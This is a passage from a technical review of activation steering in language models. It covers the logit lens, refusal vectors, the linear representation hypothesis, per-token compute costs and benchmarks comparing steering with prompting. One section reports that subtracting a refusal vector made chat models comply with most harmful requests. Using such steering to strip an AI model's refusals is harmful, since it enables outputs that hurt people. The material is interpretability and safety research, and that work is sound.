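*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a much closer link between steering and the output head. The study used questions with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia". At each layer, Billa applied the logit lens, which passes the hidden state straight through the output head, and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. Billa also made a difference-of-means vector for one answer at each layer, added it on prompts whose correct answer was the other one, and measured how much the first answer's probability rose.

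Billa compared the best logit-lens accuracy for each pair of answers with the largest effect of steering. Across 23 or 24 pairs, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For continents, for example, peak accuracy was about 70 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector for odd and even numbers had almost no effect. When Billa passed that vector through the output head, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target word.

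Part of this correlation comes from the many concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 10 percent, the correlation was still 0.84 or more in three models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

Steering at the middle layer, a common default, failed on factual completions. Billa tested five broader sets of prompts on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, including arithmetic, capitals and analogies. At layer 13, steering raised the target's probability by less than 1 percentage point in every set. At layers chosen using the logit lens, it raised the probability by 16 to 39 percentage points in four of the five sets.

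Another test was whether steering could change answers from London to Paris. Steering at layer 22 made Gemma complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 left the text unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

The middle layers contained the relevant information. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small network trained to read Gemma's hidden states recovered 91 percent of the answers from layer 5, although logit-lens accuracy stayed at zero until about layer 18. Billa concludes that a vector works when it points towards the target word in the output head, and that it isn't enough for the information to be present.

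### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use "middle" for different layers. Billa steered exactly halfway through the network, while Wu and colleagues' best layers were 52, 61 and 69 percent of the way through. Near the halfway point, their steering switched only 5 of 210 pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 4 in Qwen 3 4B, hardly more than a random vector did. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, it switched 53 pairs at 52 percent of the network's depth. So Wu and colleagues would also have judged steering at the exact middle a failure on two of their three models.

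Differences in layer depth don't resolve the disagreement about how steering works. Billa's explanation treats the output as roughly the sum of what the hidden state and the steering vector would each produce if passed directly through the output head. If this held at every layer, removing the output directions should have ruined tool steering at all of them, but it did so only near the end of the network. The logit lens may still help in choosing a layer, because it indicates where a model has nearly finished turning information into words. But logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering both rise with depth, and the correlation between them across layers fell to about 0.5 when Billa controlled for depth.

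The tasks also differ in whether the prompt lists the possible answers. In the tool experiments, the prompt includes all 15 names, so later layers can look up the name of whichever tool the vector favours. In the factual tests, the prompt mentions England or Big Ben, and later layers may retrieve "London" from it again and override the vector. Neither study tested this explanation, but listing the possible answers in the factual prompts could test it.

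The choice of measure probably matters less. A very unlikely token's logit can change a lot while its probability barely changes, because multiplying one in a billion by 1,000 gives only one in a million. But Billa also compared the generated text, and steering at the middle layer did not change it.

Logit-lens accuracy requires a single-token correct answer, so Billa's results with this measure don't cover behaviors such as refusing a request or writing politely. For refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, and found that steering worked from the middle layer onwards.

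A small experiment in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) also suggests that words aren't enough to steer every behaviour. Makwana used the Jacobian lens to build steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to each behaviour. The method worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capital letters, but was unreliable for complex ones that a few words don't describe well.

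### How a refusal vector reaches the output

Researchers can use refusal to study how a middle-layer vector affects a behaviour that lasts for a whole reply. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors for three chat models by difference of means. They steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 15, where Billa's logit-lens accuracy for factual answers was still zero in the base version of the model.

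The models complied with 80 to 85 percent of 100 harmful requests when the vector was subtracted, and with at most 3 percent of 100 harmless requests when it was added.

Cheng and colleagues then blocked different routes through the network. For attention, they separately froze the values and the attention pattern, meaning the weights computed from the queries and keys for each position. To freeze either one, they ran the model without steering at each decoding step, saved the values or attention weights, and used them in the steered run.

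They also removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values, leaving any changes that it had caused in other parts of the network, and did the same for the feedforward parts. The table shows how many percentage points of the steering effect each change removed, averaged over harmful and harmless requests:

| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
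| Attention pattern | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Attention values, all effects | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Attention values, direct effect | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Feedforward parts, direct effect | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.2 |

Freezing the attention pattern mattered little, so the vector doesn't work mainly by making the model look at different parts of the text. This is partly a consequence of adding the vector at every position. An attention head passes on a weighted average of what it finds at each position. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights, which add up to one, and V is the matrix that the head applies to each hidden state, then, leaving out normalisation:

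Σ aᵢ · V(hᵢ + α · v) = Σ aᵢ · V hᵢ + α · V v

The last term doesn't depend on the weights. With normalisation, its size varies with the text but its direction stays the same, so each head adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream.

Cheng and colleagues passed these fixed directions through the output head, a method called the logit lens. One refusal vector for Gemma, trained on example replies, produced meaningless tokens, including fragments of web addresses, when read directly. After two attention heads had transformed it, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The logit lens can therefore miss the meaning of a vector that later layers turn into recognisable words.

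This part of refusal steering looks rather like a fixed bias towards refusal words. But the feedforward layers also matter, and their response to the vector can depend on the text. Cheng and colleagues showed how the vector travels through the network, but they didn't test whether a fixed logit bias could produce refusals as reliably.

Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors from three methods in Gemma and Llama. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but relied on mostly the same connections. In Gemma, about 10 percent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect on the logits. The connections identified for one vector also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent of the effect. The study covered only refusal and only one layer in each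 model, so other behaviours may work differently.

### Whether a direction is a concept

If three rather different vectors can all produce refusal, it is unclear which is the direction for refusal, though the linear representation hypothesis implies that there should be one. In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic described two parts of the hypothesis. The first is that concepts combine by addition, so a model represents feedback in an informal style as the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality. The second is that a vector's length represents intensity, so a text that is only possibly about Monday has a smaller component in the Monday direction. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses, and the weak form covers only some.

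Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that produced four behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

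Hewitt interprets the results as evidence that models process directions in a highly nonlinear way. But even a fixed logit bias, which involves no later layers, can favour different words at different strengths. Suppose a model is choosing between four words, with these invented numbers:

| Word | Original logit | Bias | Logit at α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 | α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
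| tea | 0 | 1 | **0.5** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| rain | −1 | 2 | 0 | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| gold | −3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 7.5 |
| moon | −6 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | **8** |

Each strength makes a different word the most probable. Adding two biases can be just as misleading. If one raises "tea" by 3 and "rain" by 2, and the other raises "gold" by 3 and "rain" by 2, their sum raises "rain" the most, though neither does so alone. It would be much harder for a fixed bias to produce four distinct behaviours over whole replies to many prompts, so Hewitt's vectors probably depend on nonlinear processing. But a direction's effect can change with its strength even where the arithmetic is linear.

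Hewitt's results are therefore evidence against treating a direction as a concept by itself. A label such as "negative sentiment" may describe what a vector does at one strength, in one model, with no other vectors added. An engineer who has tested a vector at a strength of 1 can't assume that a strength of 2 gives more of the same behaviour, or that two tested vectors are safe to combine.

Hewitt searched for vectors with this odd property, so one could object that a difference of means might represent a concept more naturally. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also artificial, and that trained vectors often steer better. That is a fair answer to the objection about naturalness. But the experiments show only that vectors with this property exist, not how often ordinary methods produce them, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may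 be truly linear.

Evidence from models' own directions is more favourable to the hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons, the individual units in the feedforward parts. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

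Even so, some of these directions seem to represent words more than concepts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

A model can also have different directions for what it says about a concept and how it acts on it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with vectors made in nine different ways. They applied the same vectors at the same strength when the models answered questionnaires about risk and when they performed tasks that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their choices. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore barely change its decisions, so developers who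 want to change a model's behaviour need to test that behaviour directly.

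## Timing measurements and operation counts: the cost per token

Steering vectors and logit biases both add very little arithmetic to a language model's computation. In some tests steering had no detectable effect on speed, but in others each token took about 50 percent longer. The difference seems to depend mainly on the software that applies the steering.

### Counting operations

A language model uses nearly all its weights to process a token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so a forward pass, one run through the whole network, takes about 16 billion operations per token. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions if the engineer has already multiplied the vector by its strength. Adding a logit bias to the whole vocabulary takes about 128,000 additions.

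These are approximate costs for several methods on a model of this size:

| Method | Extra operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Logit bias for every token | 128,000 | 0.0008% |
| Steering vectors at all 32 layers | 131,000 | 0.0008% |
| LM-Steer's learned matrix | 34 million | 0.2% |
| Projecting a direction through the output head at every step | 1 billion | 6.5% |
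| Extra model with 1 billion weights | 2 billion | 12.5% |
| Extra model as large as the first | 16 billion | 100% |

W_U · v never changes, so an engineer can compute it once and store it as a logit bias instead of projecting the direction at every step. The one-time projection takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to generate one token.

Methods that recompute the bias at each step vary widely in how much computation they add. LM-Steer's bias depends on the context but adds little, because the software can apply the learned matrix to the final hidden state and then use the output head as usual. DExperts runs an expert and an anti-expert, which would add 25 percent to the computation if each had a billion weights. LogitTilt makes two predictions with the same model, which roughly doubles the computation. TokenBias also queries the model, but only once.

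### The cost of a steering prompt

A developer could instead ask for the behaviour in the prompt, but the model then has more text to process. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, counted the operations for Llama 2 7B when a 100-token steering prompt is placed before a 20-token instruction. They report an overhead of 83.57 percent for processing the steering prompt, which is its share of the new total. Processing both takes about six times as many operations as processing the instruction alone.

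The steering prompt adds much less computation once the model starts its reply. Each new token attends to 100 more positions, which adds 0.41 percent to the work. The steering prompt also takes up a smaller share of the prompt processing when the rest of the input is long, and accounts for only 0.77 percent with a 16,000-token input.

Even the sixfold increase overstates the delay in many applications. A GPU processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so 100 extra prompt tokens take much less time than 100 extra tokens of reply. If every conversation starts with the same steering prompt, the software can avoid most of the extra processing by storing the prompt's keys and values and reusing them, though the stored prompt still takes up memory and each new token still attends to it.

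Bao and colleagues also developed a steering method that adds a trained vector at only four prompt positions, typically the first two and last two tokens. For a 128-token reply, this takes 1/37 as many additions as steering every position, but it saves only about 590,000 of roughly 1.9 trillion operations. The more useful saving may be that the software doesn't have to intervene while the model writes.

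For the same reason, editing fewer numbers doesn't noticeably speed up the model. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) changes at most 100 individual activations, compared with 4,096 for contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B. This may make the edit more precise, but it saves only about 4,000 additions out of the billions the model performs for each token. The software may also have to intervene in more places, because the method chooses activations from across the network.

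### Why measured times disagree

When a GPU generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU can read roughly 3 trillion bytes per second. Llama 3.1 8B is about 16 billion bytes at the usual precision, so reading it once takes about 5 ms. The arithmetic takes a small fraction of a millisecond. A few thousand more additions should therefore have no visible effect, unless the software that triggers them makes the GPU wait.

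Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that steering had no visible effect on the generation speed of Llama 3.3 70B. They steered layer 26 of 80 and generated one reply at a time on four H100s, using 80 prompts and replies of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Time per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 ms |
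| Adding a fixed vector | 60.62 ms |
| Moving a hidden state to a target value if it falls below a threshold | 60.84 ms |
| Reflecting a hidden state across the threshold if it falls below it | 61.29 ms |

The largest difference was 0.67 ms, about 1 percent, and two of the steered runs were faster than the unsteered one. Herbster and colleagues reasonably attribute the differences to measurement noise. Steering added 0.3 GB to a peak memory use of 141.7 GB.

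In an earlier test, reported in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) found that activation steering raised the time per token from about 10 ms to 15 ms. They used one H100 GPU, generated one reply at a time, and averaged three runs on 100 science questions. The gap was wider when they processed 16 questions together.

Model size can explain part of the disagreement. Belitsky and colleagues don't name the model they timed, but most of the models in their study had between 360 million and 8 billion weights. A fixed delay of 5 ms would add 50 percent to a 10 ms step but 8 percent to a 61 ms step. Even so, a 5 ms delay would have been obvious in Herbster and colleagues' results.

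The software is therefore the more likely cause. Herbster and colleagues used hooks, functions that the machine-learning library PyTorch calls after a layer runs. Belitsky and colleagues used the public package steering-vectors. Adding a vector that is already in the GPU's memory takes microseconds, but the code could take much longer if, for example, it copies the vector to the GPU again for every token.

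Batching, or generating several replies together, usually spreads fixed overhead across the replies because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch. A fixed delay per step shouldn't grow with the batch, so the wider gap at 16 questions suggests that some of the extra work increased with the number of texts. Differences in reply length may also have contributed, if the GPU had to keep working until it finished the longest reply in each batch.

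### Serving many users

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) developed EasySteer to make steering practical for services with many users. It adds steering to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently. EasySteer wraps each layer of the model and applies the steering edit to its output before the next layer starts.

They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU with less memory bandwidth than an H100. All the steering vectors contained only zeros, so the software did its usual work without changing the text. This kept reply lengths equal and made the timings easier to compare. The table shows tokens per second, with the percentage of unsteered speed in brackets:

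| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 (89%) | 58.6 (86%) | 9,194 (90%) | 7,244 (96%) |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 (79%) | 56.8 (84%) | 8,991 (88%) | 7,074 (94%) |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 44.4 (66%) | 52.3 (77%) | 8,307 (81%) | 6,854 (91%) |

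With three vectors at every layer, EasySteer keeps 81 to 91 percent of normal throughput for batches, which is the result Xu and colleagues emphasise. Single requests ran at 66 to 77 percent of normal speed.

Most of the delay seems to come from having the steering software active, rather than from the extra arithmetic. Adding three vectors at every layer of this model takes about 129,000 additions per token, or roughly 0.004 percent of the operations in a forward pass. For long single requests, steering one layer added 2.3 ms per token, and steering all 28 layers added 2.8 ms.

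These percentages also depend on the model's speed without steering. The model took almost 15 ms per token on single requests, although the A6000 should be able to read its weights in about 4 or 5 ms. Software delays probably account for much of the difference. In a faster setup, the same steering delay would be a larger share of the total time.

EasySteer was faster than two earlier steering packages, pyreft and repeng. On long replies in batches, with steering at every layer, its throughput was 10.8 times pyreft's and 22.3 times repeng's. On long single requests, it was only 2.0 and 1.6 times as fast. Much of the advantage therefore comes from vLLM's continuous batching, which starts a new request as soon as another finishes, whereas the older packages used fixed batches.

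### A different vector for each request

Users of a shared service may want different behaviours, such as a formal style for one and shorter answers for another. This doesn't increase the arithmetic, because each user's hidden state still receives one vector. Storing each user's settings also takes little space. At two bytes per number, a steering vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 kilobytes, and a full logit bias about 256 kilobytes.

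When requests in a batch use different steering vectors, the software must track which hidden states belong to each request and add the right vector to them, even as requests enter and leave the batch. If every request uses the same vector, an engineer can build it into the layer as a constant bias, which removes the need for both this tracking and a hook. Xu and colleagues' timing tests don't cover batches with a different vector for each request, so EasySteer might be slower in that case.

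A logit bias needs the same matching, but only once per step, after the forward pass. None of these studies timed a logit bias. In well-written software, it should be about as fast as steering at one layer. It should also be easier to add to an existing service because it doesn't modify the layers.

### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated edits by changing the stored keys and values, a method they call cache steering. They used it to make models reason step by step:

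1. Write pairs of prompts that contain example questions. In one prompt of each pair, the example answers include reasoning, and in the other they give only the final answer.
2. Take the difference of means at the last token, once for the keys and once for the values in each layer.
3. For a new question, let the model process the prompt, then add these vectors to the stored keys and values at one position.

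The edit in each layer is:

K' = K + c_K · S_K

V' = V + c_V · S_V

Here K and V are the stored key and value, S_K and S_V are the steering vectors, and c_K and c_V set their strengths. The model then generates its reply as usual, and every new token can attend to the edited position.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache edit takes about 65,500 additions for the whole reply. Ordinary steering at one layer takes more than that after 16 tokens, though both amounts are tiny. The practical advantage of cache steering is that no steering code runs during generation. In Belitsky and colleagues' test, it took about 10 ms per token, the same as no steering.

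Cache steering could also make it easier to give each user a different vector, because every request has its own stored keys and values. But if several users share a stored prompt, the software would need a separate copy of any position it edits.

A method that adds no time per token can still take longer per reply if it makes replies longer. Across the four reasoning benchmarks, cache steering lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's average reply from 156 to 297 tokens, so generating a reply would take nearly twice as long. Some of the added length was intended, since the aim was to produce more reasoning, but asking the model to think step by step increased the average to only 175 tokens.

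Other kinds of steering can also change reply length far more than they change the time per token. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion, a fixed vector at high strength increased the average reply from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues used steering to reduce a reasoning model's output by 40 percent. Cohen and colleagues' fixed logit bias, which shortened Llama's replies to maths problems by 8 percent, probably saved far more computation than it added.

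### More expensive conditional methods

Checking a condition before steering can take little compute. The two threshold methods in Herbster and colleagues' test compute one dot product per token, about 16,000 operations for a 70-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers. Other methods use a more complex condition, or search for the best correction while the model generates text.

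*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds. It uses an earlier method, SaP, for comparison. SaP treats a safety classifier as a boundary in activation space. When a hidden state is on the unsafe side, SaP uses gradient descent to find a nearby safe one, which takes many iterations before the model can continue.

Tran and colleagues' method, BarrierSteer, uses a small neural network to give each hidden state a safety score b, which is negative if the state seems unsafe. It then calculates the correction directly. With a single classifier, the formula is:

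h' = h + [m / (g · g)] · g

m = max(0, −g · (h − h_previous) − k · b)

The vector g is the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The vector h_previous is the previous token's hidden state, and k is a positive number that controls how strongly the method reacts. The formula gives the smallest change that meets the method's safety condition, so the software doesn't have to search for that change.

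For example, suppose h_previous is (2, 1), h is (1, 1), g is (1, 0), b is −0.5 and k is 1. Then m is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the corrected hidden state is (2.5, 1).

The software must still run the classifier and compute its gradient, which takes more steps than adding a fixed vector. Tran and colleagues found that BarrierSteer's steering step was 58 to 79 times faster than SaP's. These figures cover only steering time, so the difference in total time per token would be smaller.

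### Making and tuning a vector

Making a steering vector usually takes only minutes, as it did for Panickssery and colleagues. Bao and colleagues trained one for Gemma 2 2B in about 1.5 minutes with ordinary next-token prediction and in up to 8 minutes with a method that compares preferred and rejected replies.

Choosing the layer and strength can take much longer. Herbster and colleagues tested fixed vectors on Llama 3.3 70B at 80 layers and five strengths. Trying every combination on their 112 test prompts about honesty would require 44,800 replies. If each reply had 200 tokens, generating them one at a time at 61 ms per token would take about six days. Batching would make this much faster, but a second model would still have to judge the replies.

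Herbster and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by testing mainly the middle layers, reusing the same range of strengths for different behaviours, and using a small set of prompts. However, the best layer doesn't transfer reliably between models. It was layer 26 or 29 of 80 in Llama, depending on the behaviour, and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B.

Bao and colleagues instead train the strength together with the vector. The usual approach for trained vectors tries 14 strengths per vector, so the compute required grows with the number of vectors. Joint training avoids this, but it first requires a search for training settings, which can take up to 768 more runs than the usual approach. They calculate that joint training takes less compute overall after about 55 vectors (768/14).

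This figure is a rough guide, because it assumes that a training run takes as long as testing one strength. The 768 training runs would take between 19 and 102 hours at 1.5 to 8 minutes each, and an engineer would have to repeat the search for each new model or layer. Joint training therefore makes the most sense for someone who needs many vectors for the same layer of one model, while a developer who needs only a few would probably do better to test the strengths directly.

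## Benchmarks of control: steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to raise a topic or adopt a style can ask for it in the prompt. Steering is worth using only if it works better than asking, or offers something that a prompt can't. When researchers first compared the two on a large scale, in early 2025, prompting worked much better. Better-trained vectors have since narrowed the gap, and some more complex methods now score higher than prompting on the same benchmark. But average scores don't show the large differences between inputs, and a vector that changes a model's answers to test questions may not change how it acts.

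### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on the task of answering an ordinary instruction while working in a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used two of Google's open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and steered each at two layers. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, it took 500 concepts from automatically written labels for sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

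The model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the strength, and the other five gave the score. A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it addressed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent, relevant reply that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly or by ignoring the concept. These are the average scores for eight of the methods:

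| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | All four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | – | 0.676 (2B only) |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
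| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

In the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short prompt for each concept, and this prompt went before the instruction. LoReFT, which Wu, Arora and colleagues group with fine-tuning, trains a small, input-dependent edit to the hidden states. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single steering vector both to detect a concept and to make replies that contain it more likely. They fine-tuned all the weights for only 20 concepts, so the row for full fine-tuning is less certain than the others.

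The same team also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the ranking was very different. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, difference of means scored 0.942, linear probes 0.940, and prompting a model to look for the concept 0.929. A direction can therefore be excellent for detecting a concept but almost useless for producing it. This fits the earlier point that a probe may rely on features that accompany a behaviour without causing it.

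### Were the concepts fair?

Some of the low scores reflect the choice of concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very specific and are not organised by subject or level of detail, and that the test instructions are a general sample rather than written for each concept.

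Poor labels especially hurt sparse autoencoders, because steering with a mislabelled feature produces the wrong concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, features from several of the sites scored about as well as AxBench's low-rank adapters. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and it stayed ahead.

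This test favoured sparse autoencoders because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts without regard to how well they would work. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

### Vectors that narrow the gap

Training makes a much larger difference than labels. AxBench included a vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 to make the desired replies more likely. It scored only 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength at random during training and scored 0.788. The paper's full method, RePS, scored 0.892. It trains on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the reply with the concept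 when the vector is added, and the other reply when the vector's direction is removed from the hidden state.

All three methods add one vector at one layer, as difference of means does. The low AxBench scores therefore came partly from poorly chosen vectors, not from a limit of additive steering.

Prompting still scored higher than RePS vectors on larger models, with 1.486 against 1.230 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B. Prompting was also better at keeping a concept out of replies to requests that invited it. On this test, it scored between 1.26 and 1.45 across the models, compared with 0.83 to 1.21 for RePS vectors.

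Bao and colleagues, who steer only four positions of the prompt, had mixed results compared with prompting. Their vectors scored higher than prompting on Gemma 2 2B at layer 10 (0.803 against 0.698) and on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma 2 9B (0.905 against 1.075). In a smaller test on Qwen, steering every position of the prompt raised the concept rating from 1.33 to 1.58 but lowered the overall score from 1.16 to 0.88, because the replies became less relevant or fluent.

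### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also works by changing hidden states, so researchers can measure the change and try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written with a steering prompt and ran them through the model again without that prompt. Subtracting the second set of hidden states from the first gives the prompt's effect at each token:

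effect = h (with the steering prompt) − h (without it)

In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v until the edited hidden states resemble those the prompt produces. It uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so the learned steering can outperform the prompt. Cai and colleagues also found that varying the steering strength helped near the output.

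*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) replaces the vector with a neural network. The method, FLAS, takes a description of the concept as input and moves the hidden state in three small steps, recalculating the direction each time. Researchers train it once, on about 16,000 concepts, and can then use it for new ones. The network has 98 million weights for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for the 9B model, far more than a steering vector.

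These are the scores on AxBench concepts for layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS, one vector at one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector at every layer, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On concepts that FLAS had not seen in training, it scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The 0.022 advantage on the larger model could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model was about 0.05 either way.

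Fixed vectors at every layer came close to prompting on the 9B model and beat it on the 2B model. Varying the vectors' strength from token to token added about 0.07 to 0.09. Part of prompting's advantage over early steering methods may therefore have come from acting at every layer, which fixed vectors can also do.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested their method on personality traits, comparing the methods at prompting's level of coherence. PSR at every layer expressed the traits more strongly than prompting in all three models, but only by about one point out of 100 in two of them. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 83.9, compared with 71.6 for prompting and 34.8 for a difference-of-means vector at one layer.

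Instructions about format were harder to copy. On a version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, the best variant of PSR scored 69.0, 68.7, 61.1 and 71.9 percent on four models, compared with 72.5, 66.8, 61.8 and 85.7 percent for prompting. Five of the 12 types of instruction include a detail such as the number of sections to write. The user can state that number in a prompt, but a single vector for "multiple sections" doesn't specify it.

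### Counting side effects

AxBench measures relevance and fluency, but not whether the model has become worse at mathematics or more willing to help with harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added such measures and compared 23 methods, including prompting, low-rank adapters and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models. For methods with adjustable strength, it compared the whole range of settings instead of a single best one.

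Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused greater side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. Methods with trained interventions tended to balance the two better than those without training. The methods that beat prompting on AxBench therefore seem to have done so partly because AxBench doesn't measure these side effects.

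The comparison depends on how Yang and colleagues combine different kinds of damage into one number. They also used layer 20 for every single-layer method, which may put simpler methods at a disadvantage. Some of the newer methods were developed at that layer, while AxBench's difference-of-means vectors did better at layer 10 of the 2B model.

Neither AxBench nor this later comparison includes a logit bias, which is unfortunate because some AxBench concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", are close to lists of words. A bias that favours those words might do well with little computation.

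### When a vector works backwards

Steering can score well on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues documented this in 2024 using contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions. The effect varied widely between questions, some behaviours hardly responded, and many vectors made the desired answer less likely on some questions.

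Their measure, steerability, starts from the difference between two log-probabilities:

m = log p(desired answer) − log p(other answer)

Researchers calculate m at several steering strengths α, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 7.4, and a negative slope means raising α lowers those odds.

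A vector added after the final normalisation has the same effect on the odds between two given tokens in every context, which illustrates how the answer letters could cause such failures. Suppose a vector adds 1 to m whichever letter marks the desired answer, but also adds 2 when that letter is A and subtracts 2 when it is B. The slope is then 3 when the desired answer is A and −1 when it is B. If the letters are balanced, the average slope is 1, even though the vector shifts the odds away from the desired answer on half the questions.

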